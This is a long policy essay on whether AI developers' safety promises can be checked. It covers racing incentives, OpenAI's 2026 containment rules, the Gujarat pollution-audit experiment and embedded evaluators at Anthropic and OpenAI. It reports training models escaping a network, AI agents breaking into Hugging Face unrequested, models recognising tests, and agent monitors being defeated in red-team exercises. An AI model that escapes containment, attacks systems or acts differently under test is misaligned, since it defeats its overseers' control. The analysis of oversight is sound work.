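Amodei admits that leading the field also speeds it up. He thinks a leading company has more influence on the others, but concedes that a company in second place would have some. Mowshowitz sees this as a reason for Anthropic not to push the frontier forward. A company that stayed slightly behind might keep much of its influence while speeding up the field less. A counterargument is that the best researchers want to work on the best models, and that safety research on older models may miss problems that appear only in newer ones. Both points seem partly right, but nobody has measured either.

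The last premise, that the company will stay careful, affects all the others. If, in the example, there is an even chance that racing will make the careful company as careless as its rivals, and it has no influence on them, its presence reduces the overall risk only from 10% to 9.1%. Extra haste that raised that risk by a tenth would cancel the benefit. Outsiders cannot observe how careful a company will be next year under greater pressure, so they have to rely on its reputation. Amodei does the same when he writes that "our track record validates the overall strategy". He says Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and its refusal of the Pentagon's terms supports this claim. Mowshowitz calls the record mixed, because at other times the company did not make such sacrifices, and sometimes circumstances forced its decision.

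The argument can also undermine the care it depends on. A manager who believes the world is safer with this company in front has a reason to see any expensive precaution as dangerous, because it might let a worse company win. Managers can be sincere each time they reason this way, and the company can still end up behaving like the others. Outsiders should therefore want evidence that the company would rather fall behind than cross some limit, which the 2023 promise seemed to provide. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. But its leaders would find that very hard to accept, especially now that the company has sold shares to the public.

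### Stricter rules in 2026

A developer's safety rules can become stricter despite competition, as OpenAI's did in 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company had begun to rewrite its safety framework after its models broke into Hugging Face. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. OpenAI said it was still working towards full safety cases, the detailed arguments that nuclear operators must make.

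In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out rules for training models, letting staff use them, and releasing them to the public. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. According to a summary in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), the company will stop training or withhold a release if the evidence doesn't meet its standard. It trains its most advanced models without an internet connection, and teams of its strongest models continually try to break out so that staff can find weaknesses.

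The rules are meant for incidents like the escape on September 20, when a model in training exploited a badly configured part of the network to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the company took two and a half hours to stop the job. It has since built a system that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, though someone still has to decide to give the order.

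OpenAI made these substantial changes while competing hard. They resemble what happened in the chemical industry, where members of Responsible Care probably had fewer accidents but did not cut pollution faster. OpenAI has a strong interest in containing a model during training, because one that escapes can wreck the company's own systems and embarrass it in public. Following the rule on withholding a release would require a greater sacrifice. An internal advisory group reviews such decisions and a board committee oversees them, but both belong to OpenAI and its parent foundation, and the company also sets the standard of evidence. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, concedes that frontier developers "largely set their own rules" and calls for mandatory ones.

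Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic give outsiders some idea of how such rules work under pressure. Mills reported in November that many no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop altogether. Several feared executives would choose profit over safety. OpenAI replied that its new requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

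The report can be read as evidence for either side. Both companies had held back models far more powerful than the ones they were selling, which is what their promises were supposed to achieve. But some insiders wanted to keep such models for internal use permanently, and a company can use a private model to build the next one faster. Competition would then continue in private, where promises about releases don't apply. Anthropic's spokesperson acknowledged that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

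### Offers to slow down together

By September, the heads of competing companies were saying that the whole industry should slow down. In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the development of better AI, and the break-in at Hugging Face had shown a large group of AI agents working together on attacks that nobody had requested. He feared that within six to twelve months a similar group could take over much of the internet. He proposed that companies leave enough time between advances to make each model safe, and that outside evaluators confirm that they had done so. He did not propose that anyone stop training.

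Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each developer gives outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. Second, developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, with help from governments where competition law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did, but the other two depend on rivals and governments.

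Within two days of the call for a slowdown, Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that it was gaining support among the heads of the largest AI companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wrote that Altman and Musk both favoured the idea, but he was much less favourable himself. He pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and questioned whether the industry should police itself at all. A slowdown would protect Anthropic's lead, whether or not the company's fears are genuine.

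The endorsements are weak evidence about any one company, because a promise to slow down if the others do requires no action while the others are still racing. Letting in outside evaluators is a stronger signal, since they might find something embarrassing. Still, the endorsements make it harder to claim that rivals will carry on whatever happens. If Altman, Musk and Amodei meant what they wrote, the main obstacle to a slowdown among their companies is that none of them can be sure the others would slow down too.

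Suppose two developers each gain 6 if both pause and 2 if both race. If only one pauses, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. Each would pause if it knew the other would, because 6 is more than 5. But a developer that thinks its rival will pause with probability *x* can expect 6*x* from pausing and 5*x* + 2(1 − *x*) from racing. It should therefore pause only if *x* is above two thirds, and it would not be that confident in a rival with a middling reputation.

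Now suppose the developer can detect eight in ten secret breaches early enough to rejoin the race and still get 2. It should then pause whenever *x* is above about 29%. With a good check, the two can cooperate even if each thinks the other will probably break its promise.

A check matters even more if the reward for cheating is larger. If racing while the other side pauses is worth 8, each developer would prefer to cheat even when it is certain its rival will keep its word, so good reputations on both sides would not save the agreement. But if a developer caught cheating ends up with 2, because the other side resumes racing, cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of discovery exceeds one in three.

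AI developers have little of this kind of information about each other. When OpenAI stopped training in September, an Anthropic executive who wanted to match the pause would have had to take OpenAI's word that it was happening. It was also unclear when the pause would end. Condon quotes OpenAI's promise to resume only when it was "confident that we have additional safeguards", a condition rivals could not have tested. *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause* describes a search of the research literature for firm conditions under which a paused developer could restart. Outside the security of model weights, its author found mostly phrases such as "reduced to an acceptable level". With conditions that vague, two companies could restart months apart while each believed it was keeping the same agreement.

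At the end of November OpenAI proposed shared capability thresholds that no developer would pass until it had shown that its safeguards worked. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) gives the company's reason, which is that a developer holding back alone can fall behind its competitors. OpenAI suggested measuring progress partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, and published how its own scores had changed. A common measure would help rivals agree on where a threshold lies. But OpenAI did not specify the first threshold or how a developer would pass it, and *OpenAI proposes shared safety rules for advanced AI* (2026) notes that the company also did not say who would verify that a developer could spot dangerous behaviour in a running system. Amodei would give much of that verification to evaluators inside each company, and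 calls their access the key to verifying any promise about pace.

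## When outside audits tell the truth

Evaluators inside a company can support a joint slowdown only if they find out what the company is doing and report it truthfully. But the company usually hopes for a favorable report, and it often chooses and pays the people who write it. Auditors in many industries work this way. In India, economists ran an experiment that tested what happens when someone else chooses and pays the auditors. Researchers have also studied American chemical plants before and after outside certification became compulsory, and the results were much less encouraging.

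### What counts as verification

Disclosure means a company publishes information about itself, such as its emissions. In an audit, an outsider examines the company. Certification is a formal statement that the company meets a standard, which may require only a written procedure for measuring emissions. Verification means using evidence the company doesn't control to establish that a claim is true, for example by taking a sample from the factory's chimney.

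A company can go through disclosure, an audit and certification without anyone checking its figures or practices. It can publish false figures, its auditor can copy them into a report, and a certifier can confirm that a procedure exists without asking whether anyone follows it.

A pass is stronger evidence when a worse company would rarely have passed too, and the same is true of a developer's acts of restraint. Outsiders can rarely work out how often a worse company would pass, because they would need to know the true answer as well as the auditor's. The economists in the Indian experiment could do so because they knew both.

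### How factories in Gujarat bought their audits

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered factories with a high potential for pollution to have an audit every year. A team visits the plant for about a day in each of three seasons, samples its waste water and boiler gases, and reports to the plant and the state's pollution regulator. Because the court saw a possible conflict of interest, it limited each team to fifteen plants a year and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row. The regulator could also strike off a firm that filed false reports. But each plant still chose and paid its auditor.

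*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that, according to plants and auditors, an audit report could cost as little as $200 to $300. Plants that admitted paying anything paid about $480 on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study, would have cost about $800. Many auditors therefore cannot have been taking all the samples a proper audit requires. The regulator thought the reports were useless and barely reviewed them. Factory owners went to court to have the audits abolished, arguing that the regulator did nothing with them.

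With the regulator's help, Duflo and colleagues tested new rules for two years, starting in 2009. Of the 473 plants that needed this kind of audit in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, they chose 233 at random to follow the new rules, while the other 240 carried on as before. Random selection avoided a problem King and Lenox had faced, which was that companies' reasons for joining Responsible Care could have affected the results.

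Under these rules, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random. The auditor received a flat $900 from a common fund, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges, which did not compete for these audits, then repeated one in five of the auditors' readings. They visited unannounced, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The more accurate half of auditors got $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800, and the least accurate quarter $700.

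Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of the plants that were under the old rules. The auditors of those plants did not know this might happen.

### What the auditors reported

One of the pollutants was particulate matter, the soot and dust from a boiler. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit, and they put 73% between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself. The colleges found only 19% in that band and 59% over the limit. A dishonest auditor had good reason to make up a reading just under the limit, because it passed the plant without looking suspiciously good. Auditors also missed some very clean plants, probably because inventing an ordinary result was cheaper than taking a measurement.

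Across all pollutants, about 56% of the colleges' readings at plants under the old rules were within the limits, but the auditors reported a figure about 29 percentage points higher. Under the new rules the gap was about 5 points, or 81% smaller.

We can estimate from these figures how informative a pass was, assuming that auditors never failed a reading that was really within the limit. Under the old rules, about 65% of the readings that should have failed passed anyway, so a pass raised the chance that a reading was within the limit only from 56% to 66%. Under the new rules, about 14% of the readings that should have failed still passed, and a pass meant a 92% chance that the reading was within the limit.

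The improvement came from the new rules, not from finding more honest auditors. Some firms worked under both sets of rules at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. Duflo and colleagues found that the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules. This casts doubt on hiring an auditor with a good name as a solution. A reputation for accuracy had some value in Gujarat, where more accurate auditors seem to have charged slightly higher prices, but the market as a whole still produced mostly worthless reports.

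### What the factories did about it

About six months after the last audits, a separate survey found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. Most of the difference was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The size of the effect depends on a few extremely dirty plants under the old rules. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good reason to think the high readings were genuine.

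The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be chance. The regulator's habits probably explain this, since a plant slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest report. When its own inspectors found a plant less than one and a half times over a limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in fewer than 10% of cases. When a reading was more than ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%.

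Duflo and colleagues tested all the changes together because 473 plants were too few to test each one separately. They have some evidence about the effect of paying auditors for accuracy. Pollution readings in the auditors' reports rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when the bonuses began, but only at plants under the new rules. This is weaker evidence than the main result, since something else might have changed at those plants at the same time.

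The changes also probably depended on each other. An auditor who gets a higher fee but faces no repeat checks can still invent the readings. If there are repeat checks but the plant still chooses its auditor, an auditor known to be lenient will keep getting work. The penalty for being caught also has to be large. If a false report is worth $100 to an auditor and only one audit in five is rechecked, the auditor is better off being honest only if they expect to lose more than $500 when caught. A higher fee helps because a better-paid auditor loses more income by being struck off.

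Pollution audits are easier to check than most, since another team can measure the same chimney ten days later. But the same conflict of interest exists in other fields. Duflo and colleagues cite a study in which the finance scholars Günter Strobl and Han Xia compared two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and one paid by investors. The agencies' ratings of the same company differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

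### Certificates for chemical plants

Responsible Care relied at first on its members' own reports. In 1996 it added reviews by other companies, but these did not look for broken laws or measure emissions. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) describes a test by the Public Interest Research Group, a campaigning organization. In 1992 the group called 192 members' plants with nine questions about policies that they were supposed to make public. Only 58% responded, and only 17% of those answered every question. Another round of calls in 1998 found that just a quarter of plants were willing and able to give the information.

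In 2002 the trade association decided to require every member to get outside certification. Accredited audit firms had to examine each company's headquarters and plants, according to *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), an early draft of their study. The first certificates were due between 2005 and the end of 2007, and companies had to renew them every three years.

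*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019), the final version of that study, followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. It compared the change in members' emissions once certification became compulsory with the change at other plants over the same years. On average, certification had no discernible effect. In the draft, emissions were falling at both groups of plants, but members' emissions did not start falling faster after 2005.

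The results for accidents were similar. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, studied 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect.

### Why the certificates made so little difference

The certificates covered management systems, meaning a company's goals, procedures and checks on its own progress. Like the programme's original codes, they set no limit on emissions, so a certifier could do the job perfectly without learning whether the plant was clean. The auditors in Gujarat, by contrast, had to report a measurement that someone else could repeat.

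ISO 14001, another certificate for management systems, seems to have worked better, which casts doubt on this explanation. It is an international standard for how a company manages its effect on the environment, and Responsible Care modelled its certificates on it. The standard requires outside audits but does not make companies publish the results, so the political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash called its sword weak. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), they found that American facilities with certificates reduced their pollution more than facilities without them. Michael Toffel reached a similar conclusion with a different method. But according to Vidovic and colleagues, a 2005 study by Andrew King and others found that the certificate showed a company was working on its management system, not that its emissions were falling.

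The difference may lie in who gets certified. Companies sought ISO 14001 certificates individually, sometimes because a customer wanted them, whereas every member of Responsible Care had to get a certificate or leave. A company already planning to clean up has more reason to seek a certificate. Potoski and Prakash tried to adjust for this, but if they did not fully succeed, the certificate may have identified improving companies without making them improve. Once an association required every member to have a certificate, it would no longer show which members were improving.

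The conflict of interest that Duflo and colleagues removed in Gujarat is another possible explanation. They list ISO 14001 among the systems in which companies choose and pay their auditors, and one of the two certificates that Responsible Care accepted was a combined version of it. But some researchers found that ISO 14001 reduced pollution despite this conflict, so the conflict can hardly be the whole explanation. Nobody has tested what would happen if the chemical association assigned the certifiers itself.

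Members may also have made the easy improvements before 2005. This fits the accident results, because Finger and Gamper-Rabindran found that the programme reduced accidents in its early years. Li and colleagues found no such benefit between 1995 and 2010, perhaps because other companies had caught up. By 2002 the law required about 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988. Early improvements explain the emissions results poorly, since members' plants were still dirtier than others and had plenty left to clean up.

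The accident study could also have missed a large effect, so its finding of "no significant effect" doesn't show whether certification changed the accident rate. The 2014 draft, which used a larger sample than the published version, included only 150 accidents in 16 years. The best estimate was that certification raised a plant's yearly chance of an accident by 0.09 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.53 points either way. Members' average chance was 0.81%, so the data are compatible with anything from about half as many accidents to about three quarters more. A supplement by Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2017), *The Effects of Third Party Certification on Voluntary Self-Regulation of Accidents*, estimates that injuries and hospitalizations fell, but the uncertainty is nearly as large as the estimates.

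Timing makes both results harder to interpret. The drafts of the two studies treat every member as certified from 2005, although some may not have had a certificate until late 2007. Members also knew from 2002 that certification was coming. If some cleaned up in 2003 to prepare, their improvement would count in the "before" period and make certification look less effective. Li and colleagues also had to guess which companies were members between 2002 and 2004. The association refused to tell them despite repeated calls and emails, even though the programme had adopted certification to gain public confidence.

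Overall, these studies are fairly good evidence that certification did not transform the industry's emissions, but they say little about accidents.

### Self-policing with inspectors nearby

The American plants also differed from those in Gujarat in that a bad result mainly affected their certificate. *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), by Short and Michael Toffel, examined which facilities covered by the Clean Air Act complied better with the law after promising the government they would audit themselves. It found that monitoring by regulators worked better than warnings, which suggests why the difference may matter.

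Heavy inspection helped, whether of the facility itself or of its competitors. Explicit threats of punishment may have worked badly because the threatened companies mainly wanted the regulator to leave them alone. Facilities with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through on their commitments.

Regulators did not choose at random which facilities to inspect or threaten, so the threatened ones may have been worse to begin with. But the finding about inspections fits the Gujarat result, where the plants most likely to face severe penalties were the ones that cleaned up. The finding also means that self-policing is least reliable in the companies that most need to improve.

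### Conditions for an informative audit

These studies support six conditions, but only two of them rest on an experiment.

| Condition | Main evidence | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The company neither chooses nor pays the auditor | False passes fell by 81% in Gujarat | Experiment, as part of a package |
| Someone repeats a sample of the auditor's work | The same result in Gujarat | Experiment, as part of a package |
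| A bad finding has consequences | The dirtiest plants in Gujarat cleaned up most; self-policing worked better under heavy inspection | Comparisons without random assignment |
| The auditor examines results as well as procedures | Certified management systems did not discernibly reduce chemical emissions | Judgement, with conflicting evidence from ISO 14001 |
| The auditor has deep enough access | Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official tests | Judgement from cases |
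| The company cannot suppress the report | Auditors in Gujarat reported directly to the regulator | Judgement |

The Volkswagen case shows why access matters even when the examiner is honest. The company's diesel cars contained software that recognized an official emissions test and ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. Regulators therefore got the wrong answer even though they measured real exhaust with good equipment. Researchers at West Virginia University began to expose the cheating when they measured the exhaust on ordinary roads. Auditors in Gujarat also arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its filters that day. AI models that can distinguish a test from real use create the same problem, and an evaluator who sees only their answers may not notice.

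The freedom to publish may matter less where a regulator receives every report. The audits in Gujarat changed what factories did even though they were not aimed at the public. Where no authority receives the reports, publication has to influence companies' behavior instead. Suppose an audit wrongly passes a bad company 14% of the time, the rate at which the reformed Gujarat audits wrongly passed bad readings. If the company can commission three independent audits and publish only the best, its chance of getting at least one pass rises to about 36% (1 − 0.86³). Outsiders who do not know about the other two audits will think the pass is much stronger evidence than it is.

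A company can also avoid a bad report by having no audit. About three in ten plants in Gujarat sent in no report in a given year, under both the old rules and the new ones. Some were exempt or had closed, but Duflo and colleagues suspect that under the old rules, especially dirty plants deliberately didn't report. A missing report therefore has to harm the company at least as much as a bad one.

### The case against heavier checking

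The new audits in Gujarat cost nearly twice what plants had been paying. Duflo and colleagues put the full cost of the reform, including new pollution equipment, at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits of cleaner air and water at $7,300, but they warn that these numbers are far from definitive. Checking a more complicated business would cost more. An accountant may take a year to learn a large client's books, so randomly assigning a new one every year would waste much of that knowledge. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases. Random assignment also requires enough qualified firms. Gujarat had dozens, but few organizations can evaluate an advanced AI model.

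The need for secrecy is a stronger objection to outside audits for some tasks than for others. Each examiner who sees a company's defences might leak them or be bribed by a thief. For the security of model weights, a few vetted examiners who publish only a general conclusion may therefore be better, though outsiders would have to trust their judgement. A company has a much weaker case for keeping test results secret when they contain no dangerous details.

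A bad audit can be worse than none. A buyer might rely on a factory's readings only if at least 80% of them are actually within the limits. With no audit, that buyer in Gujarat would have assumed about 56% and stayed away. A buyer who believed a pass under the old rules would have gone ahead and been wrong about one time in three. A better audit reduces this danger but does not remove it, because people rely on it more. It can also become less reliable over time. Duflo and colleagues followed their reform for only two years, and they warn that the people doing the repeat checks might eventually start colluding with the auditors.

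Heavier checking may also make people inside a company less candid. An engineer who expects an auditor to publish her doubts may stop writing them down, and the auditor then won't see them. American aviation deals with this by keeping some reports from the regulator. Since 1976 pilots and controllers have been able to report their own mistakes to NASA, which removes their names before sharing what it learns. The Federal Aviation Administration generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents, and the agency still carries out its usual inspections. A company could likewise let staff report mistakes in confidence while auditors test its products separately, as long as it could not use the confidential channel to keep a dangerous result from the auditors.

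## Which claims by AI developers can now be checked

A few outsiders can now check some of what AI developers say about safety, mostly because the developers have given them access. Evaluators have worked inside Anthropic since October 2026 with access close to an employee's, and in November OpenAI agreed to a more limited arrangement with four organizations. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have also imposed duties that a company cannot drop when they become expensive. Claims about testing and reporting are easier to check than they were a year ago, but outsiders can still learn very little about the security of model weights.

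### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, had begun work at the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators received company equipment and workspace. METR publishes its own risk assessments, and Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto them. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the non-profit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, get less access and less freedom to publish.

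The headline of *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) said that the company would not be able to silence the six independent evaluators, which is only partly right. Three weeks later, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), about how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

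In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate of the speedup just below a factor of two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its estimate, but readers could not have learned the estimate on their own and could easily have imagined a figure like 1.3.

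Anthropic pays Accenture for evaluation, but does not pay METR. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) reports that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. An evaluator with so much business at stake has a reason to be lenient, as the auditors in Gujarat did when factories chose and paid them. Anthropic concedes that pooled or government funding would be better, and its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that nobody has yet settled how to fund such work, what evaluators should see or how they should report their findings.

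### OpenAI's four assessors

In September Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. The agreements OpenAI announced on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* are narrower than that promise.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months looking for signs that models try to subvert their developers' control. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far and will set its own priorities within that run. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will review OpenAI's tests for deception and similar faults. Goodfire studies models' internal workings, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks a lot like contract work, though he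 is glad OpenAI is getting the help.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work starting in early December. Transluce accepts no payment beyond computing, equipment and a place to work. OpenAI approves the staff, decides whether to grant further access and can request redactions. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

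The most serious restriction is that Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Such models worried staff at both companies in November. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with some authority over the company will read them, but the public will have to trust the committee to act on them.

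If an engineer tells Apollo that a team skipped a test, Apollo cannot publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that if an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's assessors, the assessors must tell the company before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages either. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

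Apollo can at least say publicly when OpenAI declines to confirm something. Outsiders would then know that OpenAI chose not to answer a specific question.

OpenAI may also delay publication. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay makes sense for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but it mainly protects the company if the finding is that a model already on sale deceives its users.

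None of these evaluators can stop a release at either company. An unfavorable report can only have an effect through publicity, the company's own leaders or a regulator. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is the stronger of the two on access and publication, but both companies chose who would examine them.

### The dispute over METR

METR now works inside both companies, so its independence matters. It says it takes no funding from the leading developers, and in August it reported raising commitments of about $71 million in six months. Most objections concern its staff and the sources of its other funding.

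Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who has since joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR's spokesperson said he joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee also recently left to work at METR.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, makes the harshest case against the arrangement. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to withdraw from the audit. METR also accepts free use of developers' models for research, which Gyges values at millions of dollars. It has only about 35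 employees, while Anthropic has thousands.

Gyges also traces a $10 million grant that METR received through a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, back to Coefficient Giving, a charitable funder whose main donors are investors in Anthropic. Gyges suspects that the money was meant for METR from the start but admits having no proof. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, finds similar overlaps across the field. For example, a METR board member was a founding adviser to Transluce. If METR and Transluce share assumptions because they share people and funders, a clean report on OpenAI from each is weaker evidence than clean reports from two unconnected evaluators.

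These ties could bias METR in either direction. Its staff might go easy on their friends. But many of the same people belong to or take money from effective altruism, a movement that has funded much of the research on catastrophic AI risks, so critics may suspect them of exaggerating the danger. An alarming report therefore does not necessarily show independence. For example, METR's finding that AI was greatly speeding up Anthropic's research supported Dario Amodei's own argument for a slowdown.

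Findings that embarrass a developer without helping its cause are better evidence, because an evaluator determined to please the developer would be unlikely to publish them. In March, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October, it published the results of a similar exercise at OpenAI, carried out with an employee of Redwood Research, which also found new weaknesses.

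METR's dependence on access is harder to address. Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time, and even an organization that does not need a developer's money may fear losing access. METR has some protection while people are paying attention, because expelling it just after a critical report would look terrible. A fixed term that Anthropic could not cut short would protect it more. Gyges also suggests that METR pay an accounting firm to publicly review its staff's conflicts of interest. This would cost little, and it would help even if many of the ties proved unavoidable because the field is small and few people who have never worked near a leading developer know how to examine one.

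### What governments can demand

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which developers signed in September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reported on December 3, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so at first each company will have a lot of say over what its auditor examines.

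California's SB 53 has been binding since January 2026. It requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, to issue a report with each new frontier model, and to tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. It also bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, and it protects employees who report such risks. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

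SB 53 lets developers revise their frameworks if they publish and explain the change, so a promise is enforceable only until the developer revises it. The fines are small for companies of this size. Even if the state were certain to catch a violation, a single $1 million penalty would not deter a shortcut worth $2 million, unless the company also feared damage to its reputation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes broadly similar duties but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. It allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations and creates an office to oversee developers.

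Neither state requires a developer to hire an outside auditor. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required outside examination, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that SB 53 kept SB 1047's concern with catastrophe but dropped the means of checking. In September, Curi found a general view that Congress was unlikely to act soon, and a White House official told her that worried companies had "every right, reason and ability to throttle their models" themselves.

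The European Union's AI Act goes further. It requires developers of the most capable models to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate a model itself, restrict its sale and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million, enough to deter much larger shortcuts than California's penalties could.

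The Commission has only begun to use these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month, after their agents had escaped from tests and broken into other systems. The Next Web had reported in October that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission can examine a product on sale in Europe but may have no authority over what developers do before release, when these break-ins happened.

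### The four tasks

Some of what a developer claims about each task is a matter of record that an outsider with the right access could confirm.

| Claim | Possible check | Access in late 2026 | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "We test our models carefully" | Repeat the tests; read unpublished results and training records | METR at Anthropic; Apollo, METR and Transluce at OpenAI, within agreed limits | Models that recognize tests; developers with no evaluators inside |
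| "We report the results honestly" | Compare public reports with private ones; search incident records | METR at Anthropic; more limited at OpenAI; regulators can investigate | Redacted evidence; incidents that nobody recorded |
| "Our model weights are secure" | Hire people to attempt a theft; inspect access logs | Mostly specialists whose findings stay private | Thefts that nobody noticed |
| "We will hold back a dangerous model" | Confirm that a pause is happening; review earlier decisions | METR could do some of this at Anthropic; none of OpenAI's four assessors has this task | What the company will do next time |

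Claims of careful testing are now much easier to check at the two companies with embedded evaluators. Until recently, outsiders usually examined a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Evaluators who can observe a model during training and see how staff use it have a chance of noticing such problems in time.

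They can also find out how much evidence supports a conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* noted that Anthropic's February finding about its models' abilities rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. Even if 16 randomly chosen employees all gave the same answer, as many as one in six of their colleagues might disagree. METR also saw five passages missing from the public report and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

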